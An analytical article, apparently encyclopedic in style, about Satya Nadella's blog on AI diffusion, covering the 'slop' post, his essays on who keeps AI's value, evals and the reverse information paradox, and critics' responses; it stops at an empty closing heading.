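# sn scratchpad: Satya Nadella's blog on AI and its spread through the economy

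## What the blog is and who writes it

sn scratchpad is the personal blog of Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. Nadella opened it on 29 December 2025 with a post of under 500 words, and in 2026 he followed that with a few longer essays. The subject throughout is artificial intelligence, and more exactly its diffusion: the way a technology passes from the people who invent it into ordinary use across firms, jobs and countries. Put roughly, Nadella's view is that the value of AI depends less on who has the strongest model than on how people use the models, who keeps what they learn by using them, and what each result costs.

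The first post was short, but it drew attention because it came from the head of a company worth about $3.5 trillion and urged people to get past arguments about "slop", a dismissive word for low-quality material mass-produced with AI. The technology site The Verge used the word in its headline, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella is now blogging about AI slop* (Warren, 2026), and others did much the same.

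The timing also helped. On 28 December the news site The Information had reported that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, did not connect properly to Gmail and Outlook, and that Nadella had complained bluntly to managers. PPC Land, a trade site for online marketing, compared the post with that report and saw a gap between Microsoft's public line and its chief executive's private views. TechSpot remarked that the post did not mention new software or quarterly results. The contrast with the Copilot report is fair, but the blog can't have been a hurried reply to it, because the domain name dates from eleven days before the report.

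### How Nadella set it up

Most of what outsiders know about the launch comes from a Bloomberg column, which ThePrint reprinted as *Why Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella needed a low-budget blog* (2026). A senior communications source at Microsoft told the columnist that the blog was entirely Nadella's idea. The domain name was registered on 17 December 2025 through the domain seller GoDaddy. The site runs on GitHub Pages, a free publishing tool from GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, and uses a plain stock template. At launch it had two links to Nadella's social media profiles but did not show his name.

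The blogger Manton Reece noticed that the site didn't mention Microsoft either, "so it feels like a personal blog". Although the template still suggests that, Nadella writes the later essays as a chief executive with products to sell. *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (December 2026) praises GitHub Copilot Fusion, a Microsoft coding product, by name and reports findings from Microsoft's work with its customers.

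The first post was 477 words long. According to the columnist, Nadella wrote it himself and showed it to only two senior colleagues before publishing it. Microsoft's press team then had to assure journalists that the blog really was his. This account seems to rest on what people at Microsoft told the columnist, and it covers only the first post. How much help Nadella had with the longer essays is unknown.

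The columnist found the post less interesting than Nadella's decision to have a blog at all. One reason given for the decision is "going direct", a mantra codified by the public relations consultant Lulu Cheng Meservey, which holds that founders and executives can now reach the public without journalists, whose interests differ from theirs. The bigger reason is the style of a personal blog. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, kept one long before taking that job, and Paul Graham, the founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, has published essays since 2001 on a site that has barely changed. The columnist thinks that Nadella wants to impress engineers, who respect a site that does almost nothing.

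In a column reprinted by ThePrint, the columnist links the blog to hiring. In AI circles, Nadella is known as a shrewd dealmaker who put money into OpenAI before ChatGPT existed, not as a visionary. The columnist argues that the best engineers tend to go where they expect meaningful work, and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had to offer enormous salaries partly because researchers thought he lacked vision. The blog therefore serves as a written record that Nadella has big ideas. The columnist adds that a cynic might call it "intellectual cosplay", but concedes that Nadella may well have interesting things to say. If Nadella had blogged twenty years ago, he might have made correct predictions about cloud computing, the foresight that later made him chief executive.

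This reading fits the look of the site better than it fits Nadella's later essays, which mostly address firms that buy AI. The columnist had one post to judge from. Battelle (2026), in *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*, read the June essay as a call to arms to the whole business community, and Estrada (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella has an AI question*, recommended the December one to finance chiefs. Recruiting may still be a motive, but customers look like the main audience.

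### The posts

- 29 December 2025: the first post, on how AI would develop in 2026 (on the blog).
- 14 June 2026: an essay on how many firms, and not only a few makers of AI models, could keep the value AI creates (on the blog).
- 12 July 2026: "The Reverse Information Paradox", on the know-how that firms give away when they use AI (on X).
- 6 December 2026: "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence", on how much AI a task is worth (on the blog and on LinkedIn).

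It is unclear whether the July essay also has a page on the blog. Nadella's December essay links to it on X, and he would probably have linked to a copy on his own site if there were one, so it may never have had a page there. But the December essay also links to X for other things, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

*If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*, an article in the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, reports another statement by Nadella. He was responding to a call from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to slow AI development. Nadella backed deliberate pacing and stronger safeguards, and he asked for wider access to AI and for firms to control their own data. Access and data control also recur in the essays, though nothing connects this statement with the blog.

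Most readers probably never visit sn scratchpad. The July essay had 6.2 million views on X when PPC Land checked, though X counts how often a post appears on a screen, not how many people read it to the end. Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*, sent readers to the LinkedIn copy on the day the December essay came out, and Estrada did the same a day later. In *On Suleyman’s Conjecture*, Battelle contrasted Amodei, who posts on his own site, with Nadella, who had posted "a long form manifesto on X", although Battelle had linked to Nadella's own site in June.

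### Some terms

Nadella writes for people who already work with AI and rarely defines his terms. He usually uses "model" to mean a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer requests. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models available at a given time. Few firms own one. Others rent access and typically pay by the token, the small unit of text that suppliers use to measure usage. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it or train it further for their own purposes.

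An example helps explain the other terms. Suppose a hotel chain receives thousands of refund requests a week by email. It could hand the work to an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps with limited human direction. The agent reads the email, looks up the booking, checks the refund rules, and either refunds the guest or passes the case to a member of staff. Each run leaves a trace, a record of the steps the agent took, including what it looked up, which rule it applied, and where it went wrong, if it did.

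The chain needs an eval, a test that scores an AI system, to find out how well the agent works. The eval might consist of 500 old requests, each with the decision an experienced manager made at the time. The score is the share of requests on which the agent reaches the same decision.

Evals and traces matter to Nadella because they let a firm change supplier. With the eval, the hotel chain can run a cheaper model over the same 500 requests and see whether it scores as well. With the traces, it can train an open-weight model to do this one job. Nadella explained this to the technology analyst Ben Thompson in June 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*. He thought that a firm's private evals might be the most important intellectual property it creates, and that each day's failures should be added to the test. A good score on old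 requests is weak evidence about new kinds of request, so a firm that never updates its eval will gradually come to rely on a less informative score.

Diffusion, in these terms, is the stage after the model exists. A frontier model may be able to handle refunds a year before any hotel lets it, and the delay may have nothing to do with the model. Someone first has to connect it to the booking system, collect the old cases, and decide who is responsible for a wrong refund.

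### Nadella's job and Microsoft's position

Nadella has had more time to blog since October 2025, when Judson Althoff took charge of Microsoft's commercial business. Warren connected the blog with that appointment, which freed Nadella to concentrate on technical work. *From the Editor's Desk*, a column on the technology site Thurrott, is much harsher, describing Nadella as a man who has given up most of his duties and now has hours to fill. The columnist admits to neither liking nor trusting Nadella, and the other evidence suggests that Nadella's role has changed more than it has shrunk. According to PPC Land, he had personally taken on product management work to repair Copilot. Thompson noticed that Nadella gave the whole keynote at Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference, apart from the product demonstrations, and thought he had become much more hands-on over the past year.

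How far to trust the essays depends partly on what Microsoft gains if readers believe them. The company earns money from AI by selling Copilot, its brand of assistants for office work and programming, and by renting out computing power through Azure, its cloud business, where demand exceeds supply. In the Stratechery interview, Nadella described turning away young AI labs that wanted raw computing chips, to keep capacity for long-standing customers. He has to divide the available capacity among those customers, Microsoft's own applications and its research.

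Microsoft also holds a stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. It resells other companies' models and builds products on them. Thompson found no documentation for running Copilot Cowork, one of the Copilot products, on anything but Anthropic's models. In June 2026 Microsoft released seven models of its own, called MAI. Nadella said Microsoft had built them from scratch so that it could license them to firms, which would then train them further on their own data.

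It suits a company in this position if the strongest model matters less than how people use it. Microsoft does not have to build the best model so long as customers will pay for a place to run, compare and adapt many of them. Battelle pointed out that Microsoft had launched the MAI models under the slogan "hill climbing machine" about a week before Nadella urged every firm to build one, and did not think this was a coincidence. Estrada likewise noted that Microsoft sells the tools for switching between models that Nadella recommends in December, but thought the underlying question was still just as important. This seems right, since a commercial interest is a reason to check Nadella's claims against actual cases but can't show that they are false.

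Competition made the argument more important to Microsoft as 2026 went on. Thompson suggested to Nadella that the company had grown complacent because of its partnership with OpenAI and was now having to recalibrate. Nadella replied that there was a lot more competition, and that he was glad Microsoft had taken the early bet. By November he was more open about one rival, admitting that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had caught Microsoft off guard (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella*). He said the traditional code editor had faded within six months of Claude Code's arrival. Nadella had told Thompson that Microsoft meant to specialise in three fields: programming, security and office work.

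Some of Microsoft's interests conflict, however. In June Nadella warned against a world in which a few models take all the value, and Battelle read this as a rebuke to OpenAI and Anthropic. But Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and that same month Nadella told Thompson that "every day OpenAI does well, Microsoft does well". His warning therefore went against his shareholders' financial interest in OpenAI.

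Firms are less free to change models than it first appears. Nadella had been describing deep customisation, in which a firm keeps training a model on its own work, and he agreed when Thompson suggested that this was possible only with Microsoft's MAI models. A firm that took up the offer in June 2026 would have kept its evals and traces and could have used them to test any other model, but the model it had spent months training would still have been a Microsoft model.

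## The first post and the argument about AI slop

In *Looking Ahead to 2026*, the first post on sn scratchpad, Nadella makes a few claims about where AI stands and then lists three things the industry still has to get right. Most of the coverage focused on half of one sentence in that list. The rest of the post includes forecasts that readers can now compare with what happened in 2026.

### Diffusion, spectacle and overhang

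Nadella calls 2026 a pivotal year for AI ("Yes, another one") because he thinks AI has left a phase of discovery and is entering one of "widespread diffusion". That was a fairly safe claim by then. Even PPC Land, the post's harshest critic, cites figures showing that 88% of organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of their business, though only a third had got beyond pilots. Such wide but shallow use is roughly what one would expect at the start of diffusion.

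Nadella also says that people are beginning to tell "spectacle" from "substance", but he defines neither word. For the hotel chain's refund agent, a demonstration on one well-chosen email would be spectacle, and a good score on 500 old requests would be closer to substance. In Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella really wants you to stop calling AI "slop"* (2026), Jez Corden doubted that AI had got past spectacle, citing the memes, the disinformation, the invented answers and the lack of profit. But Nadella claimed only that people were beginning to tell the two apart. Techdirt's *Microsoft CEO Laments Criticism Of “AI Slop”* found little wrong in the post but made the more telling complaint that Nadella left out how far technology companies had misrepresented what AI could do. Sellers' own demonstrations are one reason buyers might struggle to tell spectacle from substance.

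Nadella calls the present situation "model overhang", in which "capability is outpacing our current ability to use it". On this view, the usual cause of delay for the hotel chain's refund agent is the work around the model, which a stronger model would not shorten.

PPC Land called the idea "convenient cover" for products that don't work, because it moves the blame from the maker to the user. It cited research from Carnegie Mellon University in which AI agents failed 70% of office tasks, and a McKinsey finding that only 39% of organisations saw any effect of AI on operating profit. The profit figure can't settle whether the models or the systems around them are at fault, because a hotel chain gains nothing from a refund agent that misreads the rules or from a capable one that can't see the bookings. The Carnegie Mellon result is better evidence against Nadella, since those agents tried the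 tasks and failed most of them. But it concerns agents from 2025 or earlier, and poor tools could have caused some of the failures. A cleaner test would keep the model fixed, improve everything around it, and measure how much the results change.

### Nadella's complaint about Copilot

Microsoft's own Copilot offers something close to that test. According to The Information, Nadella emailed engineering leaders working on the consumer version. When a manager on the thread remarked that Google's Gemini was getting better at working with files in Google Drive, Nadella answered that Copilot's links to Gmail and Outlook mostly "don't really work" and called them "not smart".

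PPC Land described this as an admission that Microsoft's flagship AI product doesn't work, which goes further than what Nadella wrote. The same news report, though not the quoted email, does describe a wider worry. Nadella and his deputies feared that AI in Office was not automating work as promised, according to the summary in The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella tells managers Copilot's Gmail and Outlook integrations ‘don't really work’*.

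PPC Land also dates the report to 28 December, the day before the post. That is probably wrong, because PYMNTS's *Microsoft's Nadella Not Happy With Copilot Development* dates it to Monday 22 December. The report therefore came a week before the post, though the blog's domain name is still older than the report.

Language models in 2025 could summarise emails. If Copilot couldn't do much with a Gmail account, the weak part was probably the software connecting the model to Gmail, which is a plain case of overhang. The email supports Nadella's description of the problem, but Microsoft can't blame its customers for it, because its own engineers had failed to use the capability.

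Another part of Copilot's history counts against Nadella's statement in the post that "what matters is not the power of any given model". Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, relays a later account from The Information of the summer of 2025, when customers were complaining that Copilot was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic for its models. "At the time, that was heresy," Lamanna says. Microsoft's remedy therefore included a better model. A model's power presumably matters until it can do the task, and in 2025 models were not yet good enough at spreadsheets. By December 2026 Nadella was arguing that models had become good enough for much office work.

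### Scaffolding or substitute

Nadella's list of things to get right begins with how people think about AI. He starts from Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, who called computers bicycles for the mind. Jobs liked to cite a comparison of how much energy animals use to travel, in which humans did badly on foot but beat every other species on a bicycle. A cyclist still has to pedal and steer, whereas an AI agent can do much of the work alone, which may be why Nadella asks for a new concept that "evolves" the old one. He wants people always to see AI as "a scaffolding for human potential vs a substitute".

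Corden thought this was either naive or wilfully dishonest. In his view investors want AI because it replaces expensive people, and Microsoft itself had laid off tens of thousands in 2025 while boasting that AI wrote 30% of its code. Nadella was setting an aim for product designers, which layoffs don't refute, though they do bear on whether Microsoft shares it. According to The Decoder's summary, Microsoft wanted Copilot subscriptions to act as "digital workers" that take on tasks like those of administrative assistants, which is stronger evidence on that point. Such a product is scaffolding for a manager but a substitute for the assistant, so Nadella's distinction depends on whose job he means, which he doesn't specify.

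### The slop sentence

In the famous sentence that comes next, Nadella asks people to "get beyond the arguments of slop vs sophistication" and to "develop a new equilibrium in terms of our 'theory of the mind'", one that allows for people having "these new cognitive amplifier tools as we relate to each other". In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and intend. An equilibrium here is presumably a settled set of expectations, so people have to relearn what they can assume about one another now that anyone might be using AI. Kotaku's *Microsoft Tells Piggies To Stop Calling It AI Slop* was unsure what the phrase meant and suspected that Nadella was too. The wording is confusing, but it does have a sensible meaning.

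Headlines at Kotaku and Windows Central turned the sentence into a demand that people stop using a word, as did TechRadar's *Satya Nadella wants us to stop calling AI "slop"*. Nadella doesn't say which words to use. He mentions both slop and sophistication, so he is also asking people who call AI output sophisticated to move on. Warren, at The Verge, kept closer to Nadella's text, writing that he wanted everyone to move beyond the arguments. 80 Level's *Microsoft CEO Kicks Off 2026 With Yet Another AI-Related Drama* (2026) suggested that the usual version might be clickbait and printed the whole passage so that readers could judge.

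The headline writers did have a point, though. When someone who sells AI asks both sides to drop an argument about its quality, the request hurts the critics more, because the sales continue in the meantime. Warren similarly attributed Nadella's wish to get past the argument to Microsoft's bet on AI agents.

Business Today's *From ‘AI Slop’ to substance* (2026) is more sympathetic but also inexact. According to the article, Nadella thinks the slop debate distracts from the harder question of impact. He does care about impact, but he discusses it elsewhere in the post. In his sentence about the slop debate, he turns instead to the question of how people deal with each other.

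Suppose an analyst at an English firm sends her manager a twelve-page report, mostly written by AI, on whether to open a warehouse in Birmingham. The report is clear and well organised, and it recommends going ahead, but it uses the rent for Birmingham, Alabama. A few years ago, twelve clean pages would have been decent evidence that the analyst had spent days on the question and had looked at the rent. They no longer are, so the manager has to ask what the analyst actually knows. Nadella is right to raise this question. Analysts could help by marking the figures they have checked, and managers could stop treating polish as evidence of care. A product could also help if it linked each figure to its source and recorded whether the author had opened the link.

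But the manager's complaint is that the rent is wrong. Better habits might help him catch the error sooner or know whom to blame, though they would take up some of the time the analyst saved, and they don't make the report right. The sentence therefore sets the complaint about quality aside. Nadella's new equilibrium still needs an answer to the argument he wants to get beyond, because how far the manager should trust such a report depends on how often such reports are wrong.

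Nadella takes quality more seriously later in the post, where he writes about building around the "jagged" edges of models, which do some hard things well and fail at some easy ones. At a Microsoft event in London some weeks later he said, "Nobody wants anything that is sloppy in terms of AI creation." TechSpot took this as a mild retreat or a slip of the tongue, but it is a retreat only from the post as headlines presented it.

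Kotaku's writer raised a different objection, that some people consider AI output slop however good it looks, because a "plagiarism machine" has interrupted or supplemented human creativity. Correcting the rent would not answer their objection. Merriam-Webster, which made "slop" its word of the year for 2025, defines it by low quality and, usually, large quantity, TechSpot reported. By that definition, the complaint about creativity is a separate one, about whose work the models copy and whose they displace. The post's closest reply is the idea of scaffolding, which is unlikely to satisfy an illustrator whose style a model can imitate.

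Kotaku and TechSpot also suspected that AI had written the post. Their only evidence was the style, and the Bloomberg columnist reported that Nadella wrote it himself. Still, the suspicion illustrates his point, since readers could not tell from the text how much of his own thinking had gone into it.

### "Microslop"

Soon after Corden's article, the nickname "Microslop" began trending on social media, and users urged one another to adopt it as Microsoft's new name. TechRadar wrote that Nadella had amplified the debate he wanted to leave behind.

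The post alone does not easily explain the anger. Techdirt's writer called it "fairly innocuous". 80 Level also blamed a faulty Windows 11 packed with AI features, soaring memory prices, and more than three years of weariness with AI. Corden complained that generative editing in Microsoft Photos and automatic subtitles in Clipchamp, the company's video editor, did not work. He feared that Microsoft was neglecting Windows and Office, on which it had built everything else. Many of the critics had received AI features they did not ask for, and a short essay on how to think about AI did not help them. Nadella could fairly reply that he was writing about the whole field, not Windows, but he runs the company that makes Windows, and his New Year outlook did not mention it.

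Microsoft then drew new attention to the nickname by blocking it on Discord, a chat service. At the start of March 2026, Windows Latest's *Microsoft gets tired of Microslop, bans the word on its Discord* (2026) revealed that the official Copilot server was blocking messages that contained the word. Users got round the filter with variant spellings and flooded the server, which moderators locked for a time. Windows Central's *Microsoft accidentally kicked off a Copilot revolt by banning the word “Microslop”* (2026) reported that the word was soon allowed again, but left open whether the block was company policy or the work of someone on the Copilot team.

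### From models to systems

Nadella's second priority is engineering. He expects firms to move from deploying single models to building "rich scaffolds", software that coordinates several models and agents. This software has to handle memory, entitlements (who may see or do what) and the safe use of tools.

In the hotel chain, a cheap model might sort incoming emails and pass only the difficult ones to a stronger model. Memory would give the agent a record of the same guest's complaint in March. Entitlements would let it refund up to £200 without approval and block its access to payroll. Safe tool use would limit it to cancelling bookings through a function that checks and records each request. None of this makes either model more capable, but the hotel could hardly let an agent issue refunds without it.

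PPC Land objected that Microsoft was planning to orchestrate many agents before it could connect one assistant to an inbox. This seems right as a criticism of Microsoft's execution, but it doesn't count against the forecast, because an inbox connection is the sort of part that Nadella was describing.

The forecast has held up well, at least at Microsoft. In the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (October 2026), Nadella said that 90% of Copilot queries now use an automatic mode, which picks among models for quality, speed and cost. The number of customers building agents on several models had grown fivefold in a year. Microsoft had also started to enforce identity and permissions outside the model, which Nadella described as separating "intelligence from authority". Because he runs Microsoft, Nadella was in an unusually good position to make his prediction come true. The 90% figure is evidence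 of how Microsoft builds Copilot, but it doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

### Permission from the public

The last priority is choosing where to use AI. Nadella writes that energy, computing power and talent are scarce, so it matters where people apply them, and that "for AI to have societal permission it must have real world eval impact". The wording is garbled, but he probably means benefits that someone can measure outside the laboratory.

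Corden read this as an admission that AI lacks public permission now. Nadella only states a condition that AI has to meet, without saying who grants permission or what happens if they refuse. He also wants consensus on how to use the scarce resources, but companies like his make most of those decisions themselves. Microsoft expects to spend $170 billion this financial year, mostly on data centres (Redmond, 2026, *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*). By June 2026 Nadella was making the point about permission more bluntly, as a warning about what politics would tolerate.

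PPC Land discussed the passage alongside a court case in Australia, where the consumer regulator accused Microsoft in October 2025 of misleading roughly 2.7 million subscribers. The regulator alleged that Microsoft told them to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel, and hid a third option, a plan without Copilot. This was an allegation about one product in one country, but it is directly relevant because customers who don't know they can refuse haven't meaningfully given permission.

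### The outlook against the figures for 2026

The number of people who pay for Copilot is an obvious check on Nadella's forecast of diffusion. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) told investors that it had over 30 million paid seats, or single-user subscriptions, for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office work. It had added more than twice as many seats that quarter as in the one before. In October the company reported growth rates but no new total, as Millward (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Microsoft puts all paid Microsoft 365 seats at 470 million. Using July's figure, there is about one Copilot seat for every sixteen Microsoft 365 seats, and the share in October was probably somewhat higher.

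Daily users of Copilot rose by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, and Microsoft had over eight times as many customers with more than 50,000 seats as a year earlier. These growth rates are impressive but hard to interpret without the underlying numbers, particularly as Microsoft had just merged the consumer and office versions into one product. They broadly fit both Nadella's claim that diffusion was beginning and the sceptics' view that most office workers were still not using Copilot.

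Seat counts measure purchases, and a firm can buy a seat that nobody uses. Some buyers may not have wanted Copilot in particular, since Microsoft also sells it in a suite called E7, with security software and tools for managing agents. Usage is a better measure, and in July Microsoft said that average weekly engagement with Copilot was on a par with Outlook and Teams. But the analyst with the Birmingham report would count as an engaged user, and quite possibly a satisfied one, while none of these figures would include the afternoon her manager lost.

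The closest these results come to measuring usefulness is a trial at NHS England, which runs England's health service, where Copilot reportedly saved staff an average of 43 minutes a day. NHS England is now giving Copilot to 505,000 people. Nadella did not tell investors how the trial measured the time saved, or whether it subtracted the time colleagues spent checking what Copilot wrote.

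## Who keeps the value from AI: the essays of June and July 2026

Nadella's two essays of summer 2026 are about who gets the gains from AI when the buyer is a company. If Copilot does save health workers 43 minutes a day, for example, the benefit might go to the staff, the patients, or Microsoft, which could charge more for Copilot. In June he warned that a few makers of AI models might take most of the gains, and in July he described one way they could do it, by learning from their customers.

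Nadella also posted the June essay, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", on X, where it drew more than 28 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future Where 'A Few Models Eat Everything'*. Climateer Invest's blog post *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) reprints most of the essay.

### The June argument

Nadella's reasoning is easier to judge as a list of steps:

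1. AI models can keep absorbing the expertise of people and firms, and turn it into a commodity that anyone can buy.
2. If firms let this happen, a few models "that eat everything they see" will take most of the value.
3. That would hollow out whole industries, as outsourcing did in the first phase of globalisation, when GDP figures looked fine but the displacement was real.
4. Politics will not tolerate such an outcome, so it can't last.
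5. Every firm should therefore build a learning loop of its own, and keep control of it.

Nadella calls the alternative a frontier ecosystem. In the passage the Miami Herald quotes, he wants this to come before building "just a frontier model", so that value "flows broadly across every company, every industry, and every country".

The second step leaves out the firms' customers. If every hotel chain could rent an agent that handles refunds as well as the best manager in the trade, no chain would have an edge in refunds. But if three rival models could do the job equally well, their makers couldn't charge much for it either, and most of the gain would probably go to the guests. Nadella wants firms to be able to switch models easily, which would reduce what a model's maker can charge. His fear is more plausible where one model is well ahead of the others, or where a model's maker starts competing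 with the firms that rent it.

The comparison with globalisation is also awkward for him. Many of the firms that moved production abroad benefited, while the losses fell mostly on workers and their towns. A learning loop owned by the firm would have done little for them. And politics did tolerate outsourcing for decades. The backlash came only after the factories had closed, so the example gives little reason to think that politics would stop a similar loss in time.

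Even if governments did intervene, they might use taxes or competition law, and firms might never need loops of their own. But a firm can take Nadella's advice without accepting his political forecast. The hotel chain has good enough reason to build a loop if doing so improves its refund agent and lets it change supplier when prices rise.

### The hill climbing machine

The loop is supposed to combine human capital and token capital. Human capital is the knowledge, judgment, relationships, ingenuity and pattern recognition of a firm's people. Token capital is the AI capability that the firm "builds and owns". By this definition, the hotel chain's eval and store of traces count as token capital, but a rented model doesn't.

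Nadella calls the loop a hill climbing machine. In computing, hill climbing is a simple search method in which you make a small change, keep it if the score goes up, and repeat. One round for the refund agent might go like this.

The chain starts with its private eval of 500 old requests. The agent agrees with the managers on 410 of them, or 82%.

The next step is training on traces. Nadella recommends a private reinforcement learning environment, which here would be a practice copy of the booking system. A model works through other old cases and receives a reward whenever its decision matches the manager's. The training adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded decisions more likely. The chain has to keep the 500 test requests out of the training, or the score could rise simply because the model had seen the answers.

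The chain also builds a knowledge base, a searchable store of its rules and past decisions. When a guest cancels a wedding party, the agent can look up the two relevant paragraphs instead of reading the whole manual, which saves tokens.

Then the chain runs the eval again. Say the agent now gets 455 right, or 91%. The chain starts using the new version, managers correct its mistakes, and their corrections become training cases and test questions for the next round.

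How well this works depends on what the eval measures. If it rewards matching the managers' past decisions, and the managers were too stingy with refunds, the chain will end up with a stingy agent that scores very well. The old emails don't show which guests gave up and booked elsewhere the next year. Nadella says private evals should measure "outcomes that matter to the business", but a manager's past decision is much easier to collect than a guest's later behaviour.

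Nadella also claims that the loop "compounds", because each improvement produces better data for the next. For a single task, the gains would probably shrink after a while. At 82% the agent makes 180 mistakes per thousand requests, and at 91% only 90, so it has fewer mistakes to learn from, and the remaining ones are probably harder. The gains could still compound if work on refunds makes it cheaper to build agents for complaints and group bookings. That seems plausible, but it depends on how much the tasks have in common.

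New models could also erode the advantage of starting early, which Nadella says will be hard to copy whatever new models can do. Next year's general model might get 455 right with no special training, and a rival chain could rent it on the day it came out. The first chain's spending on training would then have given it only a year's lead. Its eval would be as useful as ever, and the new model would still need the knowledge base to find the chain's own rules. I would therefore advise the chain to put the eval and the knowledge base ahead of the training.

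### Changing the model without losing the veteran

Nadella offers a test of whether a firm controls its own AI. The firm should be able to replace a "generalist" model without losing the "company veteran" expertise in its learning system. The hotel chain would keep its eval, traces and knowledge base. It would lose the expertise in a trained model's parameters, but it could use the traces to train a replacement, so it would still pass the test.

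A harder case is a chain that keeps its evals, traces and agents on Microsoft's platform. It can choose among models from several makers and replace one with another without losing anything, so by Nadella's test it is in full control. But Microsoft could still raise the price of the platform by 30%.

The chain can take its 500 test requests with it in a spreadsheet. The traces may be harder to move if only Microsoft's tools can read them properly. The agents are probably the hardest, because someone has to rebuild their permissions and connections to the booking system, then check that they still don't pay out £2,000 by mistake. If all this costs more than the price rise, the chain will stay with Microsoft and pay the higher price. The State of AI, a website on AI in business, rightly says that "own your loop" and "own your loop on our platform" are different commitments.

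So the test should also cover whether the firm could move the whole loop to another provider, and what that would cost. Hardly any firm could do it for free, and most already depend on other companies for email and payroll. Still, the chain could keep copies of its traces in an open format and try running one agent elsewhere before it signs a long contract. Nadella's July essay doesn't cover moving the whole loop. He asks what happens if "any one model you are using is taken away", and recommends that firms train models "within the tenant boundary", meaning inside the customer's separate area on a cloud provider's system.

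### Arrow's paradox and Nadella's reversal

"The Reverse Information Paradox" takes its name from a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962, in "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention". Arrow argued that free markets invest too little in research, partly because information is hard to sell. In a sentence that PPC Land quotes, he wrote that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then the purchaser already has it for free.

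Suppose a consultant offers the hotel chain a way to halve its fraudulent refund claims. The chain asks what it is before agreeing to a fee, and the consultant explains that most of the fraud comes from bookings made and cancelled within the same hour. The chain now has the information and no longer needs to pay for it. Patents partly solve this problem because an inventor who holds one can explain the invention and still charge for its use.

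In Nadella's version, the buyer gives away know-how. The hotel chain rents a model for its refund agent, and the agent refuses a refund to a woman who cancelled too late. A manager overrules it because she books forty rooms for a conference every March. One such correction is worth little, but ten thousand give the model's supplier a fair picture of when a good hotel manager bends the rules. If the supplier trains its next model on those corrections, a rival chain can rent much of that judgment. Nadella says the first chain has then paid twice, in money and in know-how. It had to reveal the know-how to make the agent useful.

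Nadella calls this leakage "exhaust", and says it includes prompts, corrections and the way agents use tools. The poppastring blog post *Reverse Information Paradox by Satya Nadella* points out that older software was different, since the seller of a copy of Word learned nothing about the contract a customer wrote in it. But firms have long faced the same problem when they hire people. A management consultant also has to learn how a client works to be useful, and may advise a competitor next year. Firms still hire consultants, and rely on confidentiality agreements that protect them imperfectly.

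Nadella also borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, describing what leaks as knowledge of time, place and circumstance "that no one else can hold". This can't be quite right, because if no one else could hold it, it couldn't leak. Some of the chain's knowledge, such as the fact that the boiler in the Leeds hotel broke on Thursday, is too local to be of use to a competitor, and is soon no use to the chain. The lasting risk is that more general judgment will leak, such as when a loyal customer deserves an exception.

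### The remedies

Nadella wants a "trust boundary" around a firm's data, traces, evals, memory and trained models, which nothing crosses without consent. He groups his advice under five words beginning with C. Control means the firm writes its own evals and owns its records. Capability means it has private environments for training. Choice means it can carry on when a model becomes unavailable. Cost means it saves money by keeping the software that assigns tasks separate from any one model. Compound is the hoped-for result of the other four, the hill climbing machine described earlier.

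Nadella also thinks firms will insist on being free to train their own models on the outputs they have paid for. Many suppliers restrict distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. He finds it ironic that model makers rely on fair use to train on public data, then restrict distillation while reserving a right to learn from what customers do.

This demand is important to the June test because the hotel chain's traces are full of the rented model's outputs. If the supplier's terms forbid training on them, the chain may have all the records it needs to build a replacement but no right to use them. Suppliers can reasonably reply that without some restriction, a competitor could cheaply copy a model that cost a lot to build. But a small model that only decides hotel refunds doesn't threaten them, and a contract could allow training one while forbidding the training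 of a rival general model.

PPC Land pointed out that Nadella doesn't explain how a smaller company without engineers would do any of this. A family business with two hotels won't build its own reinforcement learning environment, and would presumably buy one from a company such as Microsoft.

### What contracts already forbid

The buyer pays twice only if the supplier learns from what the buyer reveals, and many contracts already forbid that. William Dinneen and Vagle (2026) write in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* that the leading AI labs currently say they do not train on what business customers put into their models. This is a large exception to Nadella's account of the present, because he is writing for those customers.

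Companies further down the supply chain make similar promises. PPC Land reports that Reddit's advertising terms of August 2025 commit its model suppliers not to train on advertisers' materials. The software company HubSpot's documentation for connecting its customer records to Claude, Anthropic's model, ruled out training on the shared data except in certain cases, for instance when customers choose to give feedback. That feedback is close to the corrections that worry Nadella most. A manager who marks an answer as wrong and types in the reason might be handing over what the rest of the contract protects.

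Companies can also change their terms. On 1 July 2026 HubSpot published new terms for a feature that would use data from customers' accounts to build a shared commercial dataset. Customers who read the terms asked how this fitted with a separate setting on AI training, and HubSpot withdrew them four days later.

Dinneen and Vagle are more pessimistic, and think the labs have strong incentives to drop or evade their promises as their market power grows. Data from businesses would improve the labs' models, which would widen their lead over open-weight models and leave customers more dependent, until the labs knew enough to compete with those customers directly. Labs also have an incentive to keep their promises, since a lab caught breaking one could lose its best customers very quickly. But customers can't easily catch a lab doing this, because a business like the hotel chain has no way to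 look inside next year's model and find its own corrections there.

So for a firm with a good contract, the reverse paradox is mostly a warning about the future. PPC Land also points out that Nadella cites no research on how much know-how suppliers gain this way and gives no method for measuring it.

### Microsoft's interest in the argument

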